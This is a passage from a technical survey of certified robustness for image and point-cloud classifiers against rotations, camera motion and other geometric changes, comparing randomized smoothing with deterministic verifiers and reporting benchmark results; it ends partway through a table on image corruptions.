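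The attacker may change some images more than others. With an average limit of 0.1, for example, they could change one image in ten by 1.0 and leave the others alone. The result therefore doesn't guarantee the answer for any individual image. It also differs from the distributional guarantee for rotations, which allows the attacker to change every image up to the same limit. *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) likewise limits how far the input distribution may move, rather than how far intensity may move within an image.

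## How are rotated point clouds and moving cameras certified?

A point cloud describes an object as a list of points in three-dimensional space, such as those recorded by the lidar (laser) scanners on cars. Rotating the cloud multiplies each point's coordinates by a matrix. The points don't have to be resampled onto a grid, so there is no interpolation error, and reversing the rotation restores the original cloud except for rounding. Smoothing over these rotations therefore needs no allowance for resampling. The same is true of Wasserstein smoothing, because flows between pixels add exactly.

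Three-dimensional rotations are difficult to certify because the result of two rotations depends on their order, so their angles do not add. Turning an object by 10° about one axis and then 10° about a perpendicular axis leaves it about 1.7° away from where the reverse order would put it. With 90° turns, the difference is 120°. Camera movement is harder still, because the change in the image depends on how far away everything in the scene is.

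### Rotation about a fixed axis

*TPC* (Chu, Li and Li, 2022) extends the method of Li and colleagues to point clouds. It shows that rotations about a fixed axis are additive, as are shears and twists along that axis. If the axis is vertical, a shear slides each point sideways in proportion to its height, and a twist turns each point about the axis by an angle proportional to its height. Neither changes the height, so the effects of two shears or two twists in a row add up.

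The additive theorem therefore applies without a correction, and a vote over copies of the cloud rotated by random angles with standard deviation σ gives a certified radius in degrees. A certificate for the received cloud also covers its unseen original, because the original is a rotated copy of the received cloud. This guarantee for an individual input requires no extra work for point clouds, although it was hard to obtain for rotated images.

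Chu and colleagues use 1,000 random copies per cloud, which limits the certified angle to 2.46σ. Certifying all rotations up to 180° with Gaussian noise therefore requires σ of at least 73°. Uniform noise over the full circle would be simpler, because an attacker's rotation would not change the distribution of the random angles. The label with the most votes would then be safe at every angle, however narrow its lead.

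### Rotation about any axis

Two rotations about different axes combine into a single rotation about some third axis, so general rotations are resolvable, or "composable" in the terms of Chu and colleagues. The general condition of Li and colleagues applies in principle, but Chu and colleagues could not use it because an attack changes the distribution of the random rotations in too complicated a way.

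They instead add Gaussian noise to the point coordinates and certify a finite set of rotated copies, as Li and colleagues do for rotated images. This requires a bound on the distance from any permitted rotation to the nearest copy.

To bound that distance, take a permitted rotation and the nearest checked one, and undo the checked rotation on both clouds. Rotations preserve lengths, so the distance between the clouds stays the same. One cloud is now the original x, and the other is x turned by a small leftover angle θ′. A point p moves along an arc no longer than θ′‖p‖, where ‖p‖ is its distance from the origin. Over all points, the L2 distance is therefore at most

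θ′(Σ‖p‖²)^½.

The leftover angle depends on the spacing of the checked rotations. Suppose that every permitted rotation has a checked one whose axis differs by at most ε and whose angle differs by at most δ, in radians, and that no rotation exceeds the angle Θ. Then

θ′ ≤ π√(δ²/4 + ε²Θ²/8).

The formula includes the factor Θ² because an error in the axis has little effect when the rotation is small. For point clouds, this formula replaces the many additional images that Li and colleagues have to compute to bound the corresponding distance between rotated images.

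The number of copies still grows quickly, because a rotation has three parameters. With M angles, the scheme uses about 4πM² axes, and so about 4πM³ rotations in total. In practice, Chu and colleagues use a slightly tighter version of the bound. For a cloud of 64 points, each at distance 1 from the origin, and rotations of up to 10°, it gives a distance of about 1.4/M. To keep this below 0.1, a distance at which their classifier has 70.8% certified accuracy, M must be 14. That means about 34,000 rotated copies and, with 10,000 noisy samples each, 345 million queries for one cloud. The average inference time they report for general rotations, 9.6 milliseconds per cloud, almost certainly doesn't include these queries.

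Tapering makes an object wider or narrower with height by multiplying the horizontal coordinates by 1 + θz, where z is the height. Two tapers in a row produce a term in z², so they do not equal a single taper. Chu and colleagues also certify tapering with a finite set of copies, but tapering has only one parameter and needs far fewer copies.

### Comparison with a deterministic verifier

Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues introduced 3DCertify in *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (2021) and describe it as the first verifier for point cloud models. It certifies an ordinary network without random sampling. It first bounds each coordinate above and below by linear functions of the transformation parameter. For a rotation by θ about the vertical axis, the point (x, y, z) moves approximately to (x − yθ, y + xθ, z), and interval arithmetic bounds the error of this approximation. A second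 program then carries the bounds through the network and checks whether any permitted rotation could change the label.

The approximation is good only for small ranges. For the point (1, 1, 1) and rotations of up to 90° either way, the bounds place the error in each horizontal coordinate between −2.47 and 1.23, an interval wider than the object. Getting a useful proof for a wide range therefore requires splitting it into smaller pieces.

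The table compares certified accuracy on ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 computer-designed objects in 40 categories. Both methods use PointNet, a standard network for point clouds, with 64 points per object. Chu and colleagues' certificates hold with 99.9% confidence. A dash means 3DCertify has no result for that range.

| Change | Range | TPC | 3DCertify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation about one axis | ±20° | 84.2% | 81.8% |
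| Rotation about one axis | ±60° | 83.8% | 81.0% |
| Rotation about one axis | ±180° | 81.3% | – |
| Rotation about any axis | up to 10° | 69.2% | – |
| Rotation about any axis | up to 15° | 55.5% | – |
| Successive rotations about three axes | ±2° each | 81.4% | 61.6% |
| Successive rotations about three axes | ±5° each | 69.2% | 49.6% |
| Twist | ±20° | 83.8% | 20.3% |
| Taper | ±0.2 | 76.5% | 23.9% |
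| Twist, taper and rotation | ±20°, ±0.2, ±1° | 63.1% | 4.6% |

For rotation about one axis, the gap is under three percentage points, and only 3DCertify's result is free of sampling error. Its guarantee weakens much more when the transformation is more complicated. Chu and colleagues also trained their networks on transformed objects and penalized inconsistent answers, so the comparison reflects differences in training as well as in proofs.

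The results for three successive rotations come from the certificate for rotation about any axis. Three rotations of up to 5° each never amount to a single rotation of more than 10°, so the two entries of 69.2% are the same result. Chu and colleagues also certify all linear maps close to the identity, which include small rotations, shears and stretches. Certified accuracy for their widest range, which contains every rotation of up to about 8°, was 59.9%, and it rose to 77.7% with CurveNet, a more recent network.

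Larger clouds widen the gap between the two methods. PointNet computes features for each point separately and keeps only the largest value of each feature. A verifier has only a range for each value, and the maximum of a thousand overlapping ranges is hard to bound tightly. Lorenz and colleagues designed better bounds for this step, which raised certification by up to 15.6%. But 3DCertify's certified accuracy for rotations of ±3° still fell from 79.1% with 64 points to 32.3% with 1,024. Smoothing uses only PointNet's votes, which are more reliable with more points, and its certified accuracy with 1,024 points was 90.5%.

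### Certificates for a change in the parameters

*3DeformRS* (Pérez, Pérez and colleagues, 2022) adapts *DeformRS*, the method for image warps, to point clouds. It adds noise to the parameters of a rotation, shear, twist, taper or general affine map and applies the two formulas of *DeformRS*. Pérez and colleagues argue that a certificate for the parameters is equivalent to one for the input because point clouds need no interpolation.

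That is true for parameters that add, such as the angle about a fixed axis, but not for three rotation angles or an affine map. Their parameters do not add when the classifier transforms a cloud that an attacker has already transformed, so removing interpolation removes only one of the two gaps in *DeformRS*.

Pérez and colleagues found large differences between the four networks they tested. CurveNet was the most robust overall, with the largest average certified radius for seven of the ten kinds of change tested on ModelNet40. Training also had a strong effect. A PointNet trained on ModelNet40 with random rotations about the vertical axis had the largest average certified radius of the four for that axis, 2.64 radians (151°). A PointNet trained without rotations on scans of real objects had a radius of 0.30 radians (17°). For rotations about all three axes, the ModelNet40 PointNet had the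 smallest radius of the four, 0.21 radians. In a separate test on two other networks, adding transformed objects to the training set changed accuracy on unchanged objects by less than 1.5 percentage points.

Sampling was also faster. For PointNet with 64 points, 3DCertify needed about 13,000 seconds on one processor to certify a rotation of 1°, and up to 89,000 seconds for 10°. 3DeformRS took about 40 seconds for each noise level, whatever the angle. For their accuracy figures, Pérez and colleagues tried several noise levels and kept the largest radius for each object. Each noise level defines a different smoothed classifier, so the certificates they count do not all belong to one classifier.

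Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, certify networks that label every point, for example as the wing or tail of an aeroplane. With thousands of points, a few always have unstable labels, which would make a joint certificate fail. Their method therefore abstains on every point where no label's probability exceeds a threshold, and corrects for the many statistical tests. With a threshold of 0.75, all remaining points share a certified radius of 0.67σ.

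They applied this to 100 objects under random three-dimensional rotations. Without smoothing, the network labelled 77% of points correctly. With a certified radius of 0.085 radians (about 5°), it labelled 69% correctly and abstained on 16%. At twice that radius, it labelled 61% correctly and abstained on 26%. They had not trained the network on rotated objects, so training on them could probably improve these results.

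The certificate has the same gap as 3DeformRS. Fischer and colleagues describe a rotation by three angles and use the additive theorem, which does not hold for these angles. The error is small when all rotations are small, but the proof does not account for it. Chu and colleagues have a valid certificate for rotations about a single axis in the same kind of task. It covers 86.1% of points at ±10°, compared with 84.8% for 3DCertify, and 70.8% at ±180°.

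### Networks that ignore rotation

A network that gives the same answer for every rotated copy of an object needs no certificate against rotation. One way to build such a network is to center each point cloud at the origin, align the directions in which its points spread out most with the coordinate axes, and average the answers over all the alignments this leaves possible. Smoothing over rotations drawn uniformly from all orientations also works, for the same reason that uniform noise over a full circle works for one axis. Both methods discard any information that orientation carries, just as a classifier that ignores rotations of handwritten digits cannot use orientation to tell a 6 from a 9.

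Invariance to rotation does not protect a classifier against other changes, such as moving individual points. Schuchardt and Günnemann (2022), in *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates*, study how invariance can strengthen a certificate against these changes. They add Gaussian noise to the input coordinates of a network that is exactly invariant. Because the noise has the same distribution in every direction, they can prove that the smoothed classifier is also invariant.

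The ordinary theorem certifies every cloud within a radius r = σΦ⁻¹(pA) of the original. If an attacked cloud lies outside this ball but some rotation brings it inside, invariance guarantees that its label is the same. The certificate therefore covers every attacked cloud X′ with

min over rotations Q of ‖QX′ − X‖ < r.

A standard matrix calculation finds the best rotation. For a network whose output is unaffected by shifts, the corresponding step is to subtract the average displacement of all the points before measuring the distance.

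Schuchardt and Günnemann prove that this certificate is the best possible for shifts. A stronger one exists for rotations because the worst-case classifier for ordinary Gaussian noise has a flat decision boundary, which a rotation-invariant network cannot have. Excluding that classifier makes the worst case less harmful and the certified region larger. In one calculation with σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.8, the certified rescaling rose from an L2 distance of 0.4 to 0.73.

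That calculation assumes a cloud whose coordinates have a combined L2 norm of 0.01, much smaller than the noise. The average norm is 10.7 for the MNIST digits converted into point clouds and 19.2 for ModelNet40. In the paper's test of rotated and perturbed clouds at those sizes, the stronger certificate certified no samples that the simpler one missed.

The simpler certificate made a large difference in the same test. Schuchardt and Günnemann moved the points randomly by a total L2 distance of 0.1, rotated the result by up to 10° and used noise with σ = 0.1. At 2°, ordinary smoothing certified almost nothing, because that rotation moves an average MNIST cloud by 0.37 and the method can certify a distance of at most 0.32 with 10,000 noise samples. The share of clouds with an invariance-aware certificate hardly changed with the angle.

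The theorem requires exact invariance, so it does not cover a network that has only learned approximate invariance from rotated examples. All the certificates for point clouds also assume that the attacker transforms the points already recorded. But a scanner that moves to a new position records different points, because some surfaces come into view and others disappear.

### Moving the camera

A camera's pose consists of its position and orientation, which together have six parameters. If a point lies X to the right of the lens, Y above it and Z in front of it, its image appears at

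(fX/Z, fY/Z),

where f is the focal length in pixels. Moving the camera forward by 0.1 metres enlarges an object one metre away by 11%, but one five metres away by only 2%. A single photograph does not give these distances, and it does not show the surfaces that a sideways movement would reveal. A certificate for camera motion therefore needs a three-dimensional model of the scene as well as the picture.

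In *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022) built the MetaRoom dataset to certify models against camera motion. It contains a dense point cloud of an entire room, from which a program can compute the view from any nearby camera pose. Their smoothed classifier takes a vote over views from random poses.

Resampling causes no error for a moving camera if the program computes every view directly from the scene instead of from another picture. Camera movements along one line then add exactly, just as rotations of a point cloud about one axis do. Hu, Liu and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 81.7% for movements of up to 0.1 metres forwards or backwards. They also tested the method on a robot arm with a camera on its hand.

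Adding noise to the camera pose takes a lot of computation, mainly because every random sample requires a new projection of the scene. *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations*, by Hu and colleagues (2023), avoids this by adding noise to the pixels instead, so one projected view can be used for any number of noisy copies. Pixel noise certifies only a ball around one image, so covering a range of poses requires a finite set of views and a bound on the pixel distance between them. The method reached about 80% certified accuracy with 30% of the projected frames.

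Pixel noise also lets a robot vote using only the picture it has received, so it needs a model of the scene only to compute the certificate. Voting over random poses requires the robot to have a scene model while it operates or to physically move its camera. Both certificates are only as accurate as the scene model. If the model omits a reflection, a moving person or a change in the lighting, the real view may differ from every view that the proof covers.

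Some papers also give deterministic proofs of robustness to camera motion, including *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* and *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026). The second paper examines a classifier for airport runways.

Cars often combine a camera with lidar, so a change in the car's position or angle alters both inputs at once. For object detection, the certificate has to give lower bounds on the system's confidence that an object is present and on how well the predicted box overlaps the true one, because a guarantee about a single label is not enough.

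*Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bounds how much a camera-guided robot's commands can change when a fixed camera shifts, for example because its mounting slips or deforms with heat. The method draws random camera poses, records the largest change in the commands during each test run, and sets a limit that a new run should stay within with a stated probability. The guarantee holds for poses drawn from the same distribution as the tests. Changes could exceed the limit more often if an attacker searches for the worst pose or the camera drifts in some other way.

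## When does a deterministic proof do better than sampling?

Randomized smoothing certifies a vote over thousands of altered copies of an image. A deterministic verifier certifies the ordinary network instead. It bounds the values each pixel can take over all permitted rotations or other changes, then bounds how far the network's outputs can move in response. The result has no sampling error, and the deployed network needs to run only once per image. However, the bounds loosen as the network gets deeper and the range of changes gets wider, so the best results are for small networks and small images.

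### Checking every distinct image

Rounding sometimes makes such bounds unnecessary. If software rounds each rotated pixel's position to whole coordinates, many nearby angles give the same image, so a range of angles produces only finitely many images. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) uses this fact in VeriVis, a program that tests one angle from each group that gives the same image. For photographs a few hundred pixels wide and rotations of up to 2° either way, the paper reports that at most 95,496 angles need testing.

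This method works for any network, including one that can only be queried over the internet. Pei and colleagues tested 15 systems, including ImageNet classifiers, driving networks and five commercial image-recognition services. On average, they verified 31.7% of the images. They define a safe classifier more loosely than the other work described here does, because they allow the top label after the change to be any of the k most likely labels for the original image.

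The number of images grows quickly when several parameters vary together. Bilinear interpolation also produces many more distinct images than rounding to whole coordinates, because pixel values change gradually with the angle.

### From pixel ranges to lines

Other verifiers check all the images in a range at once. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, gives every pixel a lowest and a highest value and calculates the corresponding limits for each neuron, layer by layer. The proof succeeds if the lower limit on the correct label's score is higher than the upper limit on every other label's score.

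Interval arithmetic treats pixels as independent, even though they all depend on the same angle. Suppose two pixels brighten together as the angle increases, one from 0.4 to 0.5 and the other from 0.2 to 0.3. A neuron that computes twice the first minus the second moves only from 0.6 to 0.7, but interval arithmetic gives a range of 0.5 to 0.8. These errors grow from layer to layer. Splitting the range of angles into small pieces and verifying each one separately reduces the errors.

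Semantify-NN, introduced in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations*, writes the transformation as extra layers in front of the network. The angle then becomes the input, so an existing verifier can check a range of angles as it would a range of pixel values. But this requires a separate bound for every sine, cosine, maximum and absolute value in the transformation, and the combined bound is often loose.

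Balunovic, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, treat the whole transformation as one function of the angle. Their system, DeepG, bounds each pixel above and below by straight lines. It finds the lower line in three steps:

1. It computes the pixel's value at a sample of angles and finds the line that lies below all these values with the smallest average gap.
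2. It calculates a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast the gap between the pixel value and the line can change with the angle.
3. It divides the range into pieces and computes the gap r at the middle of each. In a piece of width w, the gap cannot fall below r − Lw/2. If the smallest of these limits is negative, lowering the line by that amount makes it valid at every angle, including those between the samples.

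The upper line works the same way. Because the bounds are functions of the angle, a verifier can track how the pixels change together. In the two-pixel example, lines would give the exact range of 0.6 to 0.7.

### Training a network to be easy to verify

DeepG was too slow to use during training. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2023) returned to intervals and made them fast to compute. The interpolation weights depend on the angle and the image size but not on the pixel values, so the verifier computes them once for a whole batch of images. It also skips the weights that are zero, typically more than 99% of them.

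The intervals are loose. In an example with a 3 × 3 image that may shrink or grow by 2%, a corner pixel of value 0.55 gets a range of 0.53 to 0.57, although its true value never exceeds 0.55. The upper bound is too high because interval arithmetic takes the largest possible weight for each neighbouring pixel, and these weights add up to more than 1.

Yang and colleagues compensate by using very small pieces and training the network for the verifier. Each training step rotates an image by a random angle and adds two losses. One is the ordinary loss on the rotated image, and the other uses the verifier's worst-case scores over a tiny interval around that angle, which are the lower bound for the correct label and the upper bounds for all others. The ordinary loss has all the weight at the start of training and half at the end.

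For rotations of up to 10° on CIFAR-10, the resulting network had a benign accuracy of 80.5% and a certified accuracy of 63.2% over all 10,000 test images. Certification divided the range into 100,000 intervals and took about half a second per image. The same network trained only on randomly rotated images had a higher benign accuracy, 83.7%, but a certified accuracy of 0.04%. A network can therefore be hard to certify because of how it was trained, even if few rotations cause it to misclassify an image.

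They also trained a network that predicts a car's steering angle from a road scene. For rotations of up to 2°, the proof confined the prediction to a range 5.4° wide on average. The range was 180° for a network with ordinary training, so the proof guaranteed nothing about that network's prediction.

### Faster lines in Super-DeepG

Super-DeepG keeps the line bounds but computes them quickly on a graphics card. In *Certified geometric robustness*, its developers Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) observe that the best lower line must touch at least one sampled value, since a line below all of them could be raised. The program therefore tries each sample in turn and calculates the best slope from a formula, instead of solving an optimization problem for every pixel. It also divides the range into equal pieces in advance, so it can process them all at once.

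On DeepG's CIFAR-10 network, it certified 65 of 100 images for rotations of up to 10°, the same number as DeepG, in 1.9 seconds per image. DeepG took 2,390 seconds per image in this comparison but 78 seconds in the tests by Yang and colleagues, so much of the apparent speed-up comes from running DeepG on a slow processor. Greater speed still allows the range of rotations to be split into smaller intervals, which improves the proof. For rotations of up to 30° on MNIST, reducing the intervals from 6° to 1° raised certified accuracy from 86% to 98%, which covers every digit that the network labelled correctly. This took 0.4 seconds per digit.

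Yang and colleagues' interval method does much worse on networks not trained for it. On DeepG's CIFAR-10 network it certified 23% of images, even with intervals of two millionths of a degree and 443 seconds per image. On Yang and colleagues' own network, both verifiers certified 63% of images in about a second.

On TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 categories, the larger of the two networks that Yang and colleagues trained for rotations of up to 5° had a benign accuracy of 32% and a certified accuracy of 17%. Super-DeepG certified 18% for a network without geometric training, which had a benign accuracy of 59%. The Super-DeepG result comes from only 100 images, but it suggests that a more precise verifier can avoid much of the accuracy loss from certified training.

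### Camera motion and the runway classifier

The certificates for camera motion described earlier need a three-dimensional model of the scene. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, by Durand, Kouvaros and colleagues, avoids this for flat surfaces such as road signs and runways. Two views of a flat surface are related by a homography, a map that keeps straight lines straight but allows perspective. In suitable coordinates, it multiplies each image position by the matrix

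H = K(R − tnᵀ/d)K⁻¹.

K contains the focal length and image centre, R and t are the camera's rotation and translation, n is the direction perpendicular to the surface, and d is the distance to the surface. If the camera only rotates, t is zero, so n and d have no effect and the scene doesn't have to be flat.

The method builds on *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which bounds each pixel by several connected line segments instead of one line. Durand and colleagues extended this to perspective and made it faster. For in-plane rotations of up to 5°, their version bounded the pixels of a CIFAR-10 image in 99 seconds instead of 910.

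They then tested existing networks on 100 images from each of three collections. The table gives the share of images certified when the camera turns by up to 5° in one direction.

| Camera rotation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll (around the line of sight) | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch (up or down) | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw (sideways) | 25% | 7% | 0% |

Roll is an ordinary image rotation, which may explain why it is the easiest to certify. On MNIST, the share of images certified against yaw fell from 76% at 1° to zero at 10°. The zeros for traffic signs are partly due to timeouts, which stopped 178 of the 600 checks on rotations and movements.

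The runway test used a network that predicts whether a runway is visible, to help a pilot decide whether to continue an approach. Durand and colleagues certified 16% of test images for camera movements of up to 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of up to 1°. Some of the other 99% may also keep their label under a 1° rotation, because the pixel bounds include images that no camera movement produces, and the proof fails if any of them changes the label. The network had no robustness training, and such training made a large difference on CIFAR-10.

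### The same rotation, certified both ways

The closest comparison with smoothing is for rotations of up to 10° on CIFAR-10. The smoothing figures come from Li and colleagues' method, which uses pixel noise to certify finitely many rotated copies.

| Method | Certified accuracy | Benign accuracy | Images certified | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | 70.6% | 83.2% | 500 | 53 s |
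| DeepG | 65.0% | 71.2% | 100 | 78 s |
| Certified training with intervals | 63.2% | 80.5% | 10,000 | 0.5 s |
| Super-DeepG | 65.0% | 74.0% | 100 | 1.9 s |

Smoothing has the highest certified accuracy, but the lead is uncertain. With only 100 images, sampling error alone is about five percentage points. The networks also differ. The architecture used for smoothing had a benign accuracy of 88.6% without any defence, whereas the small network of Yang and colleagues reached 83.7% after training on rotated images. The times come from different machines and do not include running the smoothed classifier after certification.

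The reported gap is much larger for wider ranges. Li and colleagues certified 63.6% of CIFAR-10 images for rotations of up to 30°, compared with 10.6% for DeepG when they allowed it about 1,000 seconds per image. This comparison may be out of date, because they also listed DeepG at 85.8% for 30° on MNIST, where finer splitting has since given 98%. Super-DeepG's tests do not include 30° on CIFAR-10.

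Smoothing has a clearer advantage for combined changes in brightness and contrast. It certified 82.4% of CIFAR-10 images for changes of up to 40% in each, while DeepG certified none at 30%. The certified training of Yang and colleagues reached 42.3%, but for a combination of very small changes: 1% in scale and contrast, 1° of rotation and a brightness shift of 0.001. 3DCertify was also weaker on combined changes to point clouds.

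However, deterministic proofs can cover details that smoothing leaves out. Yang and colleagues account for the clipping of pixel values to the range from black to white, whereas Li and colleagues assume in their brightness certificates that no clipping occurs.

### What each proof promises

Yang and colleagues argue that probabilistic certificates may be inadequate for uses such as driving because a range certified as safe may not be. This risk is adjustable. With a failure probability of 0.1% per image, 500 certificates should include at most 0.5 false ones on average. Reducing that probability a millionfold, to one in a billion, lowers the largest radius that 10,000 copies can certify by only about a tenth, from 3.2σ to 2.9σ.

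A deterministic proof is certain only if its mathematics and code are correct. When Durand and colleagues reimplemented the method of Batten and colleagues, they added points that the original calculation of the Lipschitz constant had omitted. A constant that is too small can make the bounds invalid, but Durand and colleagues do not report that any earlier certificate was wrong.

More importantly, the two kinds of proof cover different classifiers. A smoothing certificate covers the smoothed classifier, not the base classifier alone, so the deployed system has to take a vote for every image, which requires up to 10,000 queries in the methods that Yang and colleagues criticize. A deterministic certificate covers the network itself, so the deployed system needs no extra computation. This favours deterministic proofs for a small network that must classify images quickly, such as one in a vehicle.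 For rotations, both kinds of proof in the table give only a distributional guarantee.

Smoothing does better on large networks. Li and colleagues used it to certify rotations on ImageNet, where they found DeepG too slow and memory-intensive to run. The CIFAR-10 networks in the deterministic tests have only five layers with trained weights.

Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation*, handle much larger ImageNet networks, including one with 152 layers. Their method searches for the worst transformation and estimates how fast the network's output can change between the points tested. The result is provably correct only under certain conditions. Otherwise, the search can miss the worst case, although they found no incorrect results on a large set of benchmarks.

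### Bounding the chance of a random failure

CC-Cert, by Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues (2021), in *CC-Cert*, uses random sampling but certifies the ordinary network. It bounds the probability that a randomly chosen transformation changes the label. Let d be half the difference between the network's two highest class probabilities, and let Z be the largest change that a random transformation causes in any class probability. The label cannot change if Z is below d. For any t > 0, the Chernoff–Cramér inequality gives

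P(Z ≥ d) ≤ E[e^(tZ)] / e^(td),

where E denotes the average over random transformations. Pautov and colleagues estimate this average from 200 random copies, choose the t that gives the smallest bound, and repeat the process 30 times. They then take the largest of the 30 bounds and divide it by 0.9 as a safety margin.

Even an exact bound on the failure probability is weaker than a worst-case certificate. Suppose a network errs only for angles between 7.00° and 7.01°. If angles are equally likely anywhere within ±10°, the failure probability is 0.05%, but an attacker who chooses 7.005° succeeds every time. Smoothing also draws random angles, but it certifies a vote over a wide range of them, which such a narrow band of errors barely affects.

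The estimate also relies on a theorem that requires the standard deviation of e^(tZ) to be about as large as its average, and rare, severe failures violate this. If one angle in 10,000 changes the answer completely and the others have no effect, there is a 55% chance that all 6,000 copies miss the failure. The calculated bound can then be practically zero, although the true failure probability is 0.01%.

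The approach suits random variation, such as slight differences in a camera's mounting angle, and it works with any network and transformation. *Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization* (2026) still uses CC-Cert for certification. Counting label changes gives a similar guarantee without the assumption about e^(tZ). If the label stays the same for all 6,000 randomly transformed copies, the failure probability is below 0.12% at 99.9% confidence.

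## How much of the guarantee survives on real photographs?

Smoothing certifies more than 90% of handwritten digits against blur, brightness changes, shifts and rotations. Photographs are harder to certify, and Li and colleagues report the widest set of results for them. On ImageNet, they certified most photographs against changes in brightness and contrast, with little loss of accuracy on unaltered photographs. For rotation and scaling, they certified less than a third, and an undefended model did about as well or better under the attacks they tried.

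### Smoothed classifiers against an undefended model

The table compares the smoothed classifiers with an undefended model of the same architecture, a standard 50-layer network. The undefended model has a benign accuracy of 74.4%. The last two columns give the lowest accuracy under any of the attacks.

| Change | Smoothed, benign | Certified | Smoothed, attacked | Undefended, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
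| Brightness ±40% | 72.2% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| Contrast and brightness ±40% | 72.2% | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Blur, squared radius up to 36 | 59.2% | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% |
| Shift up to 100 pixels | 73.0% | 50.0% | 69.2% | 46.2% |
| Blur, shift, contrast and brightness | 61.6% | 32.8% | 47.4% | 4.0% |
| Rotation ±30° | 46.2% | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Scaling ±30% | 50.8% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |
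| Rotation ±30°, brightness ±20% | 45.8% | 26.8% | 36.8% | 21.2% |
| Scaling ±30%, brightness ±30% | 50.8% | 23.4% | 36.0% | 8.8% |

If the smoothed model's certified accuracy is higher than the undefended model's accuracy under attack, the smoothed model is more robust, and better attacks could not change this. Where it is lower, as for rotation, the undefended model's true worst-case accuracy could still be below the certified figure.

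Stronger attacks could plausibly narrow the gap for rotation. Raising the number of random angles from 10 to 100 cut the undefended model's accuracy from 47.8% to 40.0%, and a stronger attack cut it to 37.0%. Engstrom and colleagues reduced a similar network's accuracy to 31% by testing a grid of rotations combined with shifts. For scaling, more attempts barely improved the strongest attack, so the gap of 23 percentage points between 49.8% and 26.4% is unlikely to close.

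Li and colleagues report no apparent loss of benign accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) for changes that need no interpolation. This holds for brightness, contrast and shifts, but defending against blur lowers benign accuracy on ImageNet by 15 points, and defending against all four changes together lowers it by 13. Defending against rotation lowers it by 28 points.

Whether smoothing is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose attackers alter some of the incoming photographs in the most harmful way known. The smoothed classifier then gives more correct answers overall than the undefended model once the altered share exceeds about 3% for contrast with brightness, 26% for blur and 97% for rotation. For scaling alone, the undefended model gives more correct answers whatever the share.

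### Does adding brightness settle the matter?

Li and colleagues explain the exceptions by arguing that a single rotation or scaling is "too weak to attack even an undefended model", and that certification lowers accuracy on unperturbed images, which also lowers accuracy under attack. They add that the exceptions disappear when the attacker can also change the brightness.

The first explanation doesn't fit rotation well, because rotation halves the undefended model's accuracy. The loss of benign accuracy matters more. A rotation attack lowers the smoothed classifier's accuracy by only 8 points, but its benign accuracy is already 28 points below the undefended model's.

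With brightness included, certified accuracy exceeds the undefended model's accuracy under attack by 5.6 points for rotation and 14.6 for scaling. But smoothing over brightness alone lowers benign accuracy by only two points, and a classifier smoothed this way might keep most of the benefit without the large loss from pixel noise. Li and colleagues did not include such a classifier in the comparison.

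Defences without a proof also do better against known rotation attacks. Engstrom and colleagues used special training and a heuristic vote to reach 56% under their grid attack. A better attack might lower that figure, but the gap between 56% and 30.4% suggests that proving robustness to rotation is much harder than improving it.

The undefended model may even be at a disadvantage here. Fischer and colleagues measured 56% accuracy for an undefended ImageNet network under 100 random rotations of up to 30°, while Li and colleagues measured 40%. Li and colleagues' rotation also blackens everything outside a central circle, so their undefended model was probably tested on masked pictures unlike its training images. The two groups also count errors differently in their attacks, so the mask may explain only part of the gap.

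### Choosing the noise level

For rotation and scaling, the pixel distance that the certificate must cover does not depend on the noise level. If that distance were 0.5, the top label would need 97.7% of the votes at σ = 0.25, 84.1% at σ = 0.5 and 69.1% at σ = 1.0. More noise therefore lowers the vote share needed for certification, but it also obscures the image.

| σ | Rotation, benign | Rotation, certified | Scaling, benign | Scaling, certified |
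|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 55.6% | 9.8% | 58.8% | 7.2% |
| 0.5 | 46.2% | 30.4% | 50.8% | 26.4% |
| 1.0 | 32.2% | 20.0% | 33.8% | 17.4% |

At σ = 0.25, only 18% of the photographs that the classifier labels correctly get a certificate for rotation. The share is 66% at σ = 0.5 and 62% at σ = 1.0. Beyond σ = 0.5, more noise reduces the number of correct labels without increasing the certified share. Even at the lowest noise level, accuracy on unperturbed photographs is 19 percentage points below the undefended model's, so tuning σ cannot recover the lost accuracy.

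An attacker may also go beyond the certified range. Li and colleagues tested wider ranges and describe the decline in certified accuracy as neither significant nor immediate, which is true for brightness but not for contrast or scaling. On ImageNet, widening the brightness range from ±40% to ±50% lowers certified accuracy from 70.0% to 69.6%. Widening the contrast range from ±40% to ±50%, with brightness kept at ±40%, lowers it from 61.4% to 45.0%. When scaling is combined with brightness, widening the scale range from ±30% to ±50% lowers it from 23.4% to 11.6%.

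### Fog, snow and other corruptions

No combination of blur, shifts, contrast and brightness changes adds snowflakes or fog to a scene, so a certificate for those four changes doesn't cover a snowy or foggy version. Accuracy on such images is measured by testing and isn't guaranteed.

On ImageNet-C, the benchmark behind the corruption results given earlier, the four-way classifier's average of 21.9% conceals large differences between the 19 kinds of corruption:

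| Corruption | Undefended | AugMix | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixelation | 19.6% | 39.2% | 55.6% |
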